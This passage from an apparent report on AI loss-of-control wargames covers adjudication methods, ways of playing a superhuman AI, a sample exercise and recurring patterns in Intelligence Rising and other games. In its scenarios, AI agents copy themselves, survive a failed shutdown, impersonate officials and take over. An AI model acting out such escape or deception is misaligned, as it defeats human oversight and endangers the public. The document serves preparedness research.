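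Players also need to know what their characters care about. Avin and colleagues found that many players had some idea of a US president's concerns but knew less about running a technology company or an AI laboratory. They tried briefing each player privately for 15 to 30 minutes and later wrote sheets describing each role. *AGI animals wargame* explains that the organisers of the Warsaw exercise on animal welfare matched roles to people's expertise. One participant still thought the campaigners were badly underprepared, because probably none of them had worked out a strategy beforehand. *AgentBnB* (2025) says that organisers of cybersecurity exercises often ask one person to be technical lead, lawyer and executive at once, which makes the roles less believable.

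The RAND exercises that Smith and colleagues describe are set 12 to 18 months in the future, so players can assume that today's institutions and technical weaknesses still exist. Scenarios set this close to the present become outdated quickly, and anyone who runs Robot Insurgency today has to update it. A scenario set later can include more capable AI, but players have to invent more of the politics.

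The pace of AI progress hardly matters in a crisis that lasts a week, but in a longer game it limits how much people can do before AI surpasses them. In a game with four turns and two actions per turn, each government gets eight actions, however urgent the players think the problem is.

Players should also know what AI can do in each turn. In Warsaw, several teams treated specialised tools as general-purpose AI, for example by trying to use software for developing meat substitutes to target their campaigns. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026) reports that detailed assumptions helped reduce unproductive "what if" debates at a workshop.

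### What each side knows

In RAND's exercise, all the players hear the same briefing and share the same uncertainty. A designer can instead give one side a fact that another side needs, and see whether the other side learns it. This takes more work, because the facilitator has to handle private messages and track who knows what. Even a shared briefing may leave people with different beliefs. Avin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people interpreted the same material differently depending on their role.

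An inject should force a decision or change the value of an earlier one. The new open-weight model in the exercises that Shamir and colleagues describe did both, because it made the government's influence over the first developer much less useful. Injects that ignore players' choices can make them feel that those choices do not matter. If players disconnect a group of data centres in the first turn, the AI should not spread from those data centres in the second. Designers can avoid this problem by preparing two versions of an important inject, which also makes the exercise less predictable. *AgentBnB* identifies predictability as another common weakness.

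### Who decides what happens?

In the 1820s, players of Kriegsspiel, the Prussian wargame, settled moves with tables and dice. Epstein (2026) writes in *Thumb on the scale* that by the 1870s many umpires relied on their own judgement because the rules were too slow, and that designers have used both approaches ever since. *War Gamers' Handbook*, a US Naval War College guide by Burns, DellaVolpe and colleagues, calls adjudication "rigid" when it follows fixed rules and "free" when it relies on expert judgement. In a semi-rigid method, the rules produce a result that the lead adjudicator can change.

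Some fixed rules involve chance. *Dice, Risk & Adjudication* (Mouat, 2025) gives several reasons for using dice, including that nobody can account for every factor and that even a good plan sometimes fails. Some players dislike dice because they associate them with children's games or gambling. Mouat, who commands the British military's wargaming school, also warns that chance can be a distraction when the leaders' decisions matter most.

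In a matrix game, a player proposes an action and gives reasons why it should work. Other players give reasons why it might fail. The strength of the arguments determines the odds, and a die roll decides the result. In a version that Mouat often uses, all players estimate the odds independently and reveal their estimates at the same time. In groups of fewer than about 20, the median becomes the chance of success, so one extreme opinion has little effect.

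### One theft under five methods

The choice of method can reverse a result. In this invented example, a company secretly tries to copy a rival's model. The company's player puts the chance of success at 60% and gives three reasons: a new employee still has a login at the rival, the rival is busy with a product launch, and the company can disguise the transfer as a routine backup. The one argument against the plan is that the rival has started to limit large transfers. The roll is 10 in every method that uses a 20-sided die.

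| Method | Basis for the ruling | Chance of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free judgement | The facilitator believes the rival would notice such a large transfer | None stated | Fails, and the rival finds out |
| Fixed rule, no dice | A theft requires a two-point lead in cyber power, and the company leads by one | 0% | Fails |
| Fixed rule with dice | The player's 60% sets a target of 9; three reasons for and one against add 2 to the roll | 70% | 12, so it succeeds |
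| Dice adjusted by judgement | The facilitator doubts the login still works and subtracts 2 instead | 50% | 8, so it fails |
| Matrix game | Five people estimate 20%, 30%, 35%, 50% and 70%; the median sets a target of 14 | 35% | 10, so it fails |

The dice rule comes from an exercise that Epstein studied. The target is (100 − the player's stated percentage chance) / 5 + 1. A player who claims a 90% chance needs to roll only 3 or higher, so the rule rewards overconfidence. It also rewards a player who thinks of more arguments for a plan than against it. In the games Epstein examined, players' own estimates averaged about 59%, but the rule gave their actions an average chance of 74%.

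Free judgement depends on the facilitator's beliefs. Someone who thinks AI companies have poor security, as the *AI 2027* team does, might allow the theft that this facilitator blocked. The fixed rule without dice is consistent, but it gives the player no credit for finding an employee with a login. A matrix game can take that into account, although it may favour people who argue well. It also works badly for secret actions, because debating the theft in front of the rival would reveal it, so the facilitator would need a panel of people outside the game.

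Epstein replayed 378 actions from nine scripted games about the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in, using language models as judges and keeping every die roll the same. Running the judge a second time changed 14% to 16% of the results when it chose the target for the roll freely, but only 3% to 6% when it could only adjust a target set by the rules. Human facilitators might be more or less consistent.

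A designer who looks only at the total number of successes could easily miss such changes. A panel of four judges reversed 40 of the results reached under the original rules, but the total rose by only 8 because most of the reversals cancelled out. Some still affected the story. A new generation of AI agents took up its predecessors' work in six of the nine games under the original rules and in all nine with the panel. That finding depended on only 15 rulings, and anyone reporting a similar result should say how few rulings it depends on.

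Downes-Martin (2013) argues in *Adjudication* that common methods break down on new problems with little experience or data. This applies strongly to loss of control, since no facilitator has managed a large case of it. He also considers the adjudicator a dominant player, whom organisers wrongly treat as an impartial controller. More rules can reduce the facilitator's influence during play. CSER reports that codifying Intelligence Rising made sessions more consistent and let less expert facilitators run them. But the rules then contain the designer's guesses, which players may be less likely to question in that form.

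### Playing something cleverer than any person

Adler could adopt his AI character's goals but not its intelligence. A designer can give an AI player more power, information or luck, but no rule can produce a plan that nobody in the room can think of. The available solutions all replace superior intelligence with something else, and each biases the game differently.

One way to build a credible crisis is to write the AI's actions in advance, as RAND does. The designers can spend weeks on a plan that the AI carries out in a day, which is perhaps the closest people can come to imitating a much faster mind. A script also gives every group the same opponent. However, the AI's scripted actions don't change when players try an unexpected countermeasure, so good defensive ideas may go unrewarded.

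An AI player could instead have certain actions that always succeed. For example, a card might guarantee that one official per turn trusts the AI's advice. The player then does not need superhuman charm, and the other players have to look for safeguards that still work when persuasion succeeds, such as requiring two officials to approve a decision. Because the card assumes the AI is this persuasive, a win that depends mainly on the card shows only what would follow from that assumption, not that a real AI would be so persuasive.

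The facilitator can instead grant new abilities gradually as the game goes on. The proposed successor to The Endgame would start the AI players as near-spectators and later let them launch cyberattacks, persuade people and take over military units. Their actual abilities would probably be secret. At the highest level, they would be almost unstoppable unless the whole world united against them. This schedule shows players why early action could matter, but it also builds in the assumption that waiting is disastrous. A designer who expects AI progress to slow down, or defences to improve along with AI, would write a different one.

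Designers can make an AI more successful by giving its player better odds on dice rolls. If an action has a 60% chance of success, letting the player roll twice and keep the better result raises the chance to 84% (1 − 0.4²). This suits tasks that a capable system might carry out more reliably than people, such as finding flaws in software. But a human player still devises the plan, so the AI may succeed unusually often with mediocre plans.

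Several people can also play the AI. The Endgame had a three-person AI team, and a reader of the designer's account suggested using an online crowd that could work much faster than the human teams. More people will usually think of more options, but they may disagree and lose track of the plan in ways that copies of one model would not. If they play separate AI factions, the game can include conflict between AIs, as in Kwa's session. But players may bring in ordinary human rivalry and make the AIs less united than real ones would be.

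*Two AI risk related game design ideas* reverses the usual arrangement by having all the players act as AI while the game master plays the rest of the world. This lets the whole group concentrate on how an AI might take over, which is good for collecting possible strategies. But the game master alone has to invent the response of every government and company, and may overlook defences that real specialists would use.

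Designers can simulate superior information more easily than superior intelligence. They could let the AI player read the other teams' private messages or choose an action after everyone else has committed to theirs, which would make an ordinary player seem very perceptive. The designers must still explain how the AI got this access, and the human teams should have some chance of noticing or preventing it.

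Leaving out the AI player, as Intelligence Rising does, avoids the problem of imitating a superior mind and leaves more time for human politics. But it also means the AI cannot mislead anyone before the end. Players may conclude that a treaty or a safety budget is enough because nothing in the game tries to get around it.

Players need to know what kind of opponent they might face. The design of The Endgame unintentionally left some players unsure whether "the AI" was an independent superintelligence or people misusing powerful models. Designers could also make that uncertainty a deliberate part of a crisis.

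A designer can also run the same scenario with a weaker AI to test how much the outcome depends on the AI's assumed powers. If players lose even to an AI no more persuasive than a skilled lobbyist, their procedures probably need improvement. If they lose only when the AI always persuades them, the result depends on whether such persuasion is possible, which the game cannot determine.

### Endings, debriefs and records

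Sometimes the players' beliefs decide the ending, as they did after the worldwide shutdown in *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*. In such cases, a designer can ask each player to write down the probability of recovery, with reasons, before any discussion. If the estimates range from 5% to 80%, the players disagree about superintelligence, and it would be misleading to summarize the result as "we lost".

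Victory conditions make the ending clearer, but they also change how people play throughout the game. The successor to The Endgame might give each team a specific goal and make every other team lose if the AI achieves its goal. This would encourage teams to cooperate against the AI while leaving room for betrayal. For research, stopping at a fixed time is often better, because players have less reason to make strange last-minute moves just to win. Mouat also warns players against judging a game's quality by whether they won.

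In the debrief, the facilitator reveals what was hidden from the players. In the early games that Avin and colleagues ran, players then assessed how well they had met their characters' goals, discussed what had surprised them and recorded any disagreement with the rulings. Those objections help expose the facilitator's biases. Downes-Martin criticises games that treat players' decisions as the main output, and Epstein values the reasoning behind those decisions more. For an emergency planner, the evidence that persuaded players to shut down a data centre is more useful than the decision itself.

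Organisers often lose the lessons of an exercise. *AgentBnB* lists the failure to record and reuse them among the common weaknesses of cybersecurity exercises. A template for recording insights and next steps helps. Australia's National AI Centre includes one in its *Test your scenario facilitator guide* (2026), which covers exercises on AI incidents in organisations. A loss-of-control exercise also needs a log of each ruling and the reason for it, because readers cannot otherwise tell whether the players' plan or the facilitator's opinion decided the result.

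### Length, size and place

One player found The Endgame about as instructive as the much longer AI Futures exercise, which suggests that longer games do not necessarily teach players more. This is one person's impression, and it concerns learning rather than data quality. If hurried rulings limited both games, the longer one may not have used its extra time for the detail that a long game can provide. The short game also saved less of participants' time than its length suggests, because 40 people playing for 90 minutes use 60 hours in total, while 12 people playing for six hours use 72.

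Large multi-team games, or megagames, can show many groups pursuing their own plans at once. The Endgame's teams included investors and the public as well as governments and AI companies. But its players had no fixed resources, so the China team could simply declare a cyberattack and a company team could simply announce a new model. After two rounds of complaining, the three people playing the public attempted some sort of coup against the US government, which was still unresolved when the game ended.

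The proposed successor would restrict teams' actions by giving them limited money, computing power, talent, infrastructure and chip-making capacity. Company players would have separate jobs, and a journalist might report events to the room. But if 13 teams each submit two actions per round and the facilitator spends two minutes ruling on each action, the rulings would still take 52 minutes per round. A three-round game would need several adjudicators, simpler rules or far fewer actions.

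Online play makes it easier to bring in distant specialists, send secret messages and keep a written record, but the designers of Intelligence Rising found that it also distracts players. An online exercise might work best when people already know their roles and have a narrow problem to discuss. Meeting in person is better suited to negotiations that depend on trust, or on noticing two teams whispering in a corner.

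Distance also affects who can portray China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran most of their games in Britain and the United States. Players who are uneasy in Chinese roles may make China behave like the United States or like a stock villain, so the game reflects what Westerners expect from China. RAND avoids asking Americans to play Chinese leaders, but the script or the facilitator then has to supply China's response.

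A specialist on Chinese politics could play the role, or at least write its briefing and advise on rulings. Repeating the game with different specialists would show whether the result depended on one person's view of Beijing. Chinese participants would be even better for some purposes, but the organisers might have to change the rules. Mouat cites China as a place where cultural attitudes can make players reluctant to use dice, so cards or written estimates might work better.

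### A worked two-hour exercise

The following illustrative design is based on RAND's two-turn format. It is meant to show how a government gets the information it needs from a company whose AI may have escaped. The scenario is set a year from now, with today's laws and institutions.

The exercise has 12 players. Six play US officials: the National Security Advisor, who chairs the meeting, and the heads of intelligence, cybersecurity, homeland security, justice and foreign affairs. Two play the chief executive and security chief of Northgate, a fictional AI company, and two play their counterparts at its rival, Birch. A China specialist plays the Chinese ambassador, and one person plays the AI. A facilitator, two advisers and two note-takers run the session.

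The hidden fact is that Northgate copied Birch's model a month earlier, and the escaped agents run on that copy. Only Northgate's chief executive knows this. Birch has a tool that can find copies of its model within an hour, but it has no reason to think the tool is needed.

| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | The facilitator explains the rules, and players read their role sheets. |
| 10–50 | Turn one. Inject 1: a cloud company finds AI agents copying themselves from Northgate's account. Inject 2, at minute 30: US intelligence detects similar activity on servers in China. |
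| 50–60 | The facilitator and advisers rule on up to five actions. Players write down who they think is responsible and how sure they are. |
| 60–95 | Turn two, one day later. Inject 3: Northgate's shutdown command has failed, and the agents are running in three countries. |
| 95–120 | The facilitator reveals the hidden fact and leads the debrief. |

If the officials disconnect the cloud company in turn one, the third inject changes so that the agents are running in only one country. When an action's outcome is uncertain, the facilitator and both advisers write down their odds separately, and a die roll against the median decides the result. Each ruling takes two minutes, so the ten-minute break has time for five.

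In the exercise, the AI's goal is to keep running until it finishes a research task. Each turn, its player chooses two of six prepared moves, such as renting more computers, impersonating an official or offering to cooperate. Renting computers always succeeds, but to impersonate someone, the player has to write a message, and the recipient decides whether to believe it. The AI is therefore no more persuasive than its player, which probably makes the exercise too easy in that respect.

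The note-takers record:

- each decision, when the players made it, who claimed the authority to make it and what evidence they cited
- each request for information, and whether the company answered fully
- when anyone first asked where the model came from
- whether Northgate's chief executive told the truth, to whom and why
- every ruling, with the three estimates and the reasons for them
- the players' written views on who was responsible, and how those views changed

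With 12 players and 75 minutes of play, each player can speak for about six minutes if they share the time equally, so the organisers should try the exercise on colleagues first and cut anything that takes too long to explain. After several runs, they could offer the chief executive legal protection for confessing early and see whether later groups learn the truth sooner.

A player who confesses does not risk prison or the collapse of a company, so a quick confession would be weak evidence of what a real executive would do. Repeated concealment would be more worrying, unless the players just enjoyed keeping a secret. The facilitator should ask in the debrief whether they did.

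## Which patterns recur, and do the rules produce them?

Intelligence Rising is the best game for checking how far rules shape results, because its designers have published both the rules and a study of what players did. The study (Gruetzemacher et al., *Futures*, 2025) covers 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. Its twelve clusters of recurring behaviour fit into six broader patterns: companies race and leave safety until late; teams steal each other's research; players divide into national blocs; governments react slowly; agreements come late and break down; and the losing side often attacks.

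Each pattern could come from the rules, the facilitator or the players, and most come from a mixture. If the rules reward theft, frequent theft in the game is weak evidence about real companies. If players keep doing something the rules don't reward, they are probably drawing on their own beliefs about the world, which may be wrong but did not come from the designers.

### How the facilitators compiled their findings

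Shahar Avin ran 20 of the games, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15, sometimes together. The team asked facilitators to fill in a form after each game, recounting the main events and ranking the prominence of eleven themes, such as espionage and military threats. Facilitators completed the form for 17 games. They had also written reports for clients about roughly a quarter of the games.

The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, had not facilitated any of the games. He gave each facilitator a summary of their own forms and asked what decision-makers need to know about AI, which behaviours recur, and how running the game had changed their views. The three facilitators answered separately in bullet points. Saeri then led a session in which they put their answers on virtual sticky notes, sorted them into clusters and agreed on labels.

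Answering separately kept any one facilitator from dominating at the start. But the facilitators had been exchanging lessons for years, so matching answers from all three are not independent observations. The facilitators are also similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they designed the game whose results they were interpreting. Nobody outside the team sorted the same material to see whether they would find different clusters.

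The study mostly gives frequencies in words, such as "most games" or "quite a few". Even a theme that appeared on all 17 forms could, at the extreme, have been missing from the other 26 games. Facilitators also probably remember dramatic endings, such as a nuclear strike in a 2021 game, more easily than quiet games in which nothing went wrong.

Existing groups arranged 38 of the games. The other five were held at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the best ways of doing good and has many members who worry about AI. Twenty-one games were held in the United Kingdom, seven in the United States, and eight fully remotely. In at least 25 games, most of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Their knowledge makes their moves more realistic, but many of them had probably read the same warnings about an AI race before playing.

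### Racing, with safety left until the end

When all research was public, the technology companies almost always raced, competing for talent as well as discoveries. Alphabet might open research centres in Europe and Africa, for example, while Tencent recruited through its popular video games. They put most of their talent into basic research and either turned to safety shortly before they reached the final technology or tried to persuade governments to pay for it. They also spent a good deal of time telling both governments how important safety was.

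No team chose to delay deploying AGI or CAIS, the game's large collection of specialised AI services, because of immediate safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered a delay in almost all games. This is the study's most reliable frequency, and it is unlikely to be due to chance. If 30 games had reached this point and teams had delayed 10% of the time, the chance of seeing no delays would be only about 4% (0.9³⁰). The result is also surprising because so many of the players already knew about the risks.

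The rules help explain it. A team that delays gives its rivals time to catch up, and nobody wins if a pause lasts until the end of the game. Suppose a player values a victory at 1 and both a pause and a catastrophe at 0. For that player, deploying a system with even a 10% chance of being safe is better than waiting. If the player instead valued a catastrophe at -100, deploying would be better only if the chance of safety was above 100/101, or about 99%. Players who cause a catastrophe in the game only have to listen to an unhappy ending, so they may take risks that they would refuse in reality.

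In the early online game that China won, which may predate the 43 games, the Chinese team spent years checking its safety procedures once it had a decisive lead. This suggests that teams neglect caution more because of competition than because they don't care about safety, although it is only one game.

Some of the competition is also built into the rules. Avin and colleagues explain that they made talent scarce partly to create tension between teams. Since talent buys research dice, and some discoveries bring in more talent, an early lead tends to grow. The facilitator can also make the race closer. Several teams often reach AGI or CAIS in the final turn, sometimes because the facilitator has introduced a missing breakthrough as an independent discovery.

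Some of the racing probably comes from the players themselves. In almost all of the first structured games, they put all the resources they could into more advanced technology, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had caused trouble. The number of research options overwhelmed some players, so they chose at random or settled quickly on something good enough. Avin and colleagues think this was partly an artefact of the game. Seeing technologies laid out in a chart also encourages people to pursue the more advanced ones, whatever they believe about AI.

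Players in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise had no scores, dice or opposing teams. Predd and colleagues report that they still often recommended investing in AI companies and relaxing energy regulations, and that they saw opportunities to give the companies sensitive or even classified data. So people can favour speed without scoring rules. But the players had just learned of China's own AGI programme, so the scenario, rather than the rules, put them in a race.

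### Stolen models and secret research

Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events in the 43 games. Late in the game, one bloc often led in research while the other led in cyber power and could steal its rival's work just before the end. The victims were frequently surprised, having spent hours building an advanced system without protecting it. Teams could pool their defences, but the thief might still succeed on a dice roll. Players also used older methods, such as bribing a rival's employees.

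Theft is a good strategy under the rules. One successful attack can capture research that took a rival several turns. Teams can attack in secret, several technologies strengthen their cyber power, and a large enough lead in cyber power is enough to win the game.

Espionage, secret research and the poaching of researchers all came up in at least one of the early free-form games, which had no cyber score or victory conditions. Players therefore did not need rules to prompt these tactics, but the rules may still explain how often players used them and how often a single theft changed the ending.

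In most games, players also secretly used underhanded tactics that they condemned in public. For instance, Microsoft might sign a treaty against advancing AI before safety research was complete, then keep advancing it in private. US companies deceived their government more often than Chinese companies deceived theirs. Independent audits of AI companies could have exposed some of this deception, but players rarely prioritised them. Setting up an audit system would use half of a government's policy actions for the turn.

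The facilitators found that secret growth in cyber power destabilised the game more than military growth, which rivals could see. Many players also seemed to feel that hacking broke fewer norms than using force. The rules don't require this view, so the preference for hacking comes at least partly from the players.

### National blocs and Taiwan

Players on the Chinese government team and those playing Tencent or Baidu spent most of their turns around the same table, planning actions together. The facilitators had introduced them as separate teams and had not told them to cooperate, so the players brought this pattern with them. It could reflect knowledge of how the Chinese state works with companies, or a stereotype shared by the players, most of whom came from Europe and North America.

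US companies usually sided with their government too, but they bargained first. A company might want favourable regulation, or agree to develop autonomous weapons in return for resources. Because these weapons were controversial, companies often researched them in secret.

Alliances were more varied in the first structured games. Avin and colleagues saw stable coalitions between governments, between organisations, and between the heads of AI laboratories. That version gave each laboratory head a separate role, which may have helped them cooperate across national lines. Later players may also have been responding to worse relations between the United States and China, or the few early games may have been unusual.

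Gruetzemacher and colleagues observe that China generally coordinates its work on safe AI more successfully, largely because it can nationalise its companies more easily. This result depends heavily on rulings by the facilitators, who treated nationalisation as acceptable in China but made it harder for a US team. The difference may well be realistic, but the games cannot confirm it, because the facilitators assumed it when they decided what would work.

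Players also portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about safety as the US government, and the games China won were often the ones where teams did the most to reduce the risks. Over the years the facilitators became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, provided Western countries kept their autonomy. Someone who expects real Chinese leaders to be more reckless could accept the facilitators' account of the games and still reject this conclusion.

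Taiwan came up often but rarely decided the outcome. In around a third of the most recent games, China moved against the island mainly because of computing power, and Chinese forces seized its chip factories. The seizures slowed US companies and sometimes helped China, if it could restart production.

The dice make it hard for a chip shortage to do more than slow research. A company rolls one die for each unit of talent, and a 5 or 6 counts as a success. If it needs one success for a breakthrough, and a blockade cuts its talent from six units to three, its chance falls only from 91% to 70%. The facilitators had also assumed that chip factories in Arizona would be running by 2026 or 2027, which reduced the effect further. A rule that made large training runs impossible below a certain supply of chips could have made Taiwan decisive.

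### Governments that react late

In most games, AI companies created problems faster than governments could deal with them. Government players often struggled to think of inventive regulations. Some still focused on misinformation, data governance and autonomous weapons while companies were trying to automate large numbers of jobs or build AGI. Governments that acted firmly on safety early in the game sometimes turned to other issues later.

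Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies outpace governments that do not act early. In the study's example, global stability falls from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. At that rate, it would reach zero in about the fifth or sixth turn, and everyone would lose. The decline is therefore weak evidence of whether real governments would keep up, because the designers chose how many problems each new technology would cause.

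How players used their limited actions is more informative. They could have prepared for AGI in the first turn, but in the first couple of turns they tended to worry about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, particularly in games before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They usually moved on to catastrophic risks later. Players with technical backgrounds focused more on new capabilities, while those from policy or business focused more on regulation and markets.

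The study excludes games with a policy tree, but these could help separate the causes of the delay. If players given a set of researched policies acted earlier, a lack of ideas would explain part of the delay. If they still fell behind, the number of actions or the speed of the technology would be a more likely cause.

US elections added to the problem. Before an election, the US team often used its actions only to keep its party in power. A change from a Democratic to a Republican president was usually very disruptive, because other countries could no longer rely on earlier agreements. Gruetzemacher told Axios in 2025 that who controls the US government tends to be one of the biggest variables in the game, and that real-world race conditions were proving just as sensitive to a change of power.

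The rules schedule this disruption only for the US, through an election roll that has no equivalent for China. Players then decide how the new president behaves, and their portrayals of Republican presidents varied widely. This difference in the rules partly explains why China appears to act more consistently. Adding a random leadership crisis in Beijing would be a simple way to test how much of the pattern it explains.

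### Agreements that come late and break down

Serious negotiations often began only when a team was about to finish AGI or CAIS, and they usually failed to produce terms both governments could accept. Even when the players wrote an agreement, it often collapsed into cyberattacks or fighting in the last minutes of the game. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop the technology together, at least one team with a lot of research talent usually broke it.

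Some of this haste comes from the time limit, since players have minutes for talks that diplomats could spend months on. Players also have no experts to draft the text or check it for loopholes. The game gives them little opportunity to settle the hardest questions before the last moment, though real negotiators might also leave them until then.

The facilitator may also encourage cheating by privately asking each team whether it will comply with a treaty, because players who had not considered cheating must then decide whether to do it. Researchers could measure the effect by asking the question in half the games and, in the others, waiting for players to propose cheating themselves.

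Counting games with "at least one defection" can also make teams seem less reliable than they are. If each of four teams independently had a 16% chance of cheating, at least one would cheat in about half of all games (1 − 0.84⁴). Most agreements could therefore be fragile even if most teams were reliable. This matters a great deal for a treaty on AGI, because one secret project might be enough to cause a disaster.

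Avin and colleagues found that agreements were easier to reach when players were inclined to cooperate and started talking early. A shared threat, such as a major accident or an unsafe technology nearing completion, also helped. Once players recognised the threat, they sometimes excused earlier spying and sabotage. The same rules can therefore produce different results, depending on who is playing and when they start talking.

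### Attacks by the side that is losing

In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked to stop the leader from completing AGI or CAIS. For example, China and Tencent might jointly hack Alphabet after learning how close it was to finishing. Other attacks used troops or autonomous weapons, and a few games included nuclear strikes.

The facilitators think the losing side attacks because it sees the other side's AI as a threat to its existence. If the winner can impose its values on everyone, waiting may seem more dangerous than war. The facilitators became more worried about this possibility as they ran more games.

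The scoring gives players a similar motive. A team about to lose has no future turns to protect, since a successful deployment ends the game. An attack with a 10% chance of keeping it in contention is better than certain defeat, even if the attack would ruin the country. A real government that came second might still have cities, allies and an economy to lose. If teams attacked less often when the game gave a partial victory to any country that kept its independence, that would suggest the scoring had caused many of the original attacks.

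Military conflict never improved the ending in the games. It destroyed data centres, killed researchers, wiped out safety work and encouraged the survivors to rush. These effects are plausible, but the facilitator decides what each attack destroys. A facilitator who believed that a limited strike could buy time for safety research might have narrated a better outcome.

### What came before the better endings

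Good endings nearly always followed cooperation between states. Players shared research, worked together on safety or agreed on regulation. Some paused development before reaching AGI or CAIS to check whether their systems were safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that such pauses often prevented catastrophe but are perhaps less realistic. Once a team had either technology, however, it would not wait.

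The rules favour cooperation at this point, because one unsafe system can ruin the result for everyone and a joint project needs fewer safety rolls. The rules therefore produce part of the link between cooperation and good endings. The facilitators thought that a good result often required an agreement that neither side would use AGI to take away the other's independence, because this made cooperation possible.

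Such a promise would be difficult to enforce. If China developed AGI first, it might break a promise to let Western countries build their own systems. Each side would need to inspect the other's most sensitive technology and confirm that its AI would respect the agreement. The facilitators know of no precedent for such close cooperation. Some countries might also have to give up existing territorial claims.

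In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety. This helped, but it did not guarantee a good ending. The pattern is weak evidence that a real government or company would do the same, because many players came from groups already concerned about AI, and a team could also champion safety to gain soft power.

### Do other exercises show the same patterns?

The series are hard to compare because they differ in what they study and report. Smith and colleagues had notetakers in every run of Robot Insurgency, but all their players were on the same side. Girven says that RAND's exercises aim at preparedness rather than prediction, so the reports concentrate on what officials would need. The AI Futures Project has published outcomes but not how often each occurred. Shamir and colleagues studied criminal misuse, so a race between governments was unlikely to arise.

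| Pattern in Intelligence Rising | *AI 2027* games and adaptations | RAND exercises | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race and neglect safety | Most games end in superintelligence, but one with a cautious US government ended in a pause | Two Moonshots players disagreed about whether to race China | Partly; leaders' beliefs can change the result |
| Teams steal models and secrets | Cyberattacks in every game; China has already stolen a model at the start | No rival teams to steal from | Yes, though the *AI 2027* scenario includes a theft |
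| China's government and companies act together | The underlying forecast has China merge its AI projects | No Chinese players | No independent test |
| Governments react late | Some are so inattentive that a company takes over their power | Robot Insurgency and European players lacked plans and information | Broadly, for different reasons |
| Agreements come late and fail | A pause succeeded in one game; another collapsed in the Warsaw game on animal welfare | All Robot Insurgency groups wanted to cooperate with China | No |
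| The losing side attacks | Some games include missile strikes, an invasion of Taiwan or a world war | Some Two Moonshots players wanted to slow China's progress | Partly; it is not always the losing side |
| Players doubt that one company could dominate the future | The leading company sometimes takes over government powers | Not tested | No |

The results differ most on cooperation, and the set-ups explain much of the difference. In the exercise where a pause succeeded, the US government wanted one from the start. In Robot Insurgency, players recommended working with China after an expert told them that a rogue AI was attacking everyone, and nobody in the room could refuse on China's behalf. In Intelligence Rising, the teams disagree about the danger, compete for victory and can cheat in secret. These results suggest that shared belief in a threat makes an agreement much easier to reach,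 but they do not show how often rival governments would come to share that belief.

Two Moonshots suggests that a leading country that fears losing its position may also be dangerous, which complicates the idea that attacks come from the losing side. Its players represented the leading country. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive measures, even if these made relations with China less stable and required the government to bypass its normal procedures. Intelligence Rising might not show this because a leading team can usually win by finishing its research.

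The disagreement about corporate power comes more from the players than from the rules. Many people in Intelligence Rising resisted the idea that one company could become rich enough to control the future. The facilitators thought this might be a sound judgement about markets or a failure of imagination, and pointed to the East India Company as a precedent. The *AI 2027* exercise starts with one US company that already has an AI that programs better than any human, so its players need less convincing. Starting both groups from the same scenario would show whether the forecast or the players' expectations caused the disagreement.

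## How much can an exercise show about the real future?

People draw four kinds of conclusion from an exercise: that something is possible, that a plan has a gap, that people tend to make a certain choice, and that an outcome is likely. Robot Insurgency could suggest all four. Its players suspected China of an attack that AI agents had carried out, so real officials might make the same mistake. The players also had no plan for shutting down compromised machines. All four groups wanted to work with China once they knew the truth, which might suggest that most officials would, or even that the two countries would cooperate in a real emergency. The exercise gives the most support to the conclusion that officials could wrongly suspect China, and the least to the prediction that the countries would cooperate, because that prediction depends on much more that the organisers had to assume.

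### From possible to likely

One run can be enough to show that something is possible. In the early online game of Intelligence Rising, a player signed a treaty without noticing that a promise not to hack had disappeared from the text. That is enough to show that a hurried negotiator can make this mistake. When a result also depends on an assumed AI ability, the game shows only how people might act if AI had it.

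Showing that a plan has a gap takes more work, because the players may not know about a plan that exists, but other people can check. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) describes a game in which a state emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally after a disaster. Another game revealed that none of the US armed services had invested enough in suppressing enemy air defences to support an early airborne assault. People could confirm these problems by checking federal procedures and military budgets.

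An exercise can show what people tend to choose only if it has enough players, and they resemble the real decision-makers and behave as those people would. Judging what is likely to happen also requires estimating how often the situation will arise and how everyone else will respond. Suppose officials who know that an AI is to blame have a 90% chance of seeking China's help. If they have a 50% chance of finding out in time, and China has a 50% chance of agreeing, the chance of cooperation is about 23% (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5). Robot Insurgency can provide evidence only about the 90% figure, because an expert tells the players that an AI is to blame and nobody plays China.

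Rubel, who headed the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, calls the knowledge that games produce "indicative", meaning that games can point to possible causes and effects but can't truly predict. He draws on John Hanley, who distinguished several kinds of uncertainty. Analysts can calculate some kinds, such as the odds that a submarine is in a particular stretch of sea. In what Hanley called structural indeterminacy, people understand too little of the problem to define it in those terms. Games suit such problems because they are loosely structured too, but for the same reason their results need a lot of interpretation. Loss of control is a clear example of such a problem, since designers have to guess what the AI can do, what its goals are and how it might spread.

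Rubel also argues that the method of adjudication limits what a game can show. If sound rules decide every result, analysts can trace the outcome back to its causes. Umpires who decide results themselves may start with the situation the organisers need for the next turn and then invent a plausible route to it. A game run this way can expose faults in a plan, but it cannot show who would win. This limit applies to most AI exercises, which depend heavily on a facilitator's rulings or a script.

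Edward Parson, who worked mainly on environmental policy and negotiation, reached a similar view in a 1996 chapter. According to the blog post *Parson: What Can you Learn from a Game?* (2007), he thought complex simulations were unsuitable for most experiments because organisers can't repeat them under controlled conditions. He also doubted they could teach decision-makers how a problem works, since this assumes the designers' model is right about what matters. He thought they were most useful for producing new ideas, provided players could criticise the simulation itself in the debrief. Smith and colleagues cite his chapter to explain why RAND uses games for AGI, where researchers do not yet know which factors matter or how they relate.

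Perla and McGrady (2011), in *Why Wargaming Works*, put even less weight on prediction. They think a game's main benefit is the experience it gives players of making decisions and living with the consequences. They want designers to spend less effort estimating which events are probable and more preparing leaders for confusion and stress, whatever happens. They also accept that nobody can replicate a live game with many players the way a computer can repeat a simulation.

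### The best evidence for prediction

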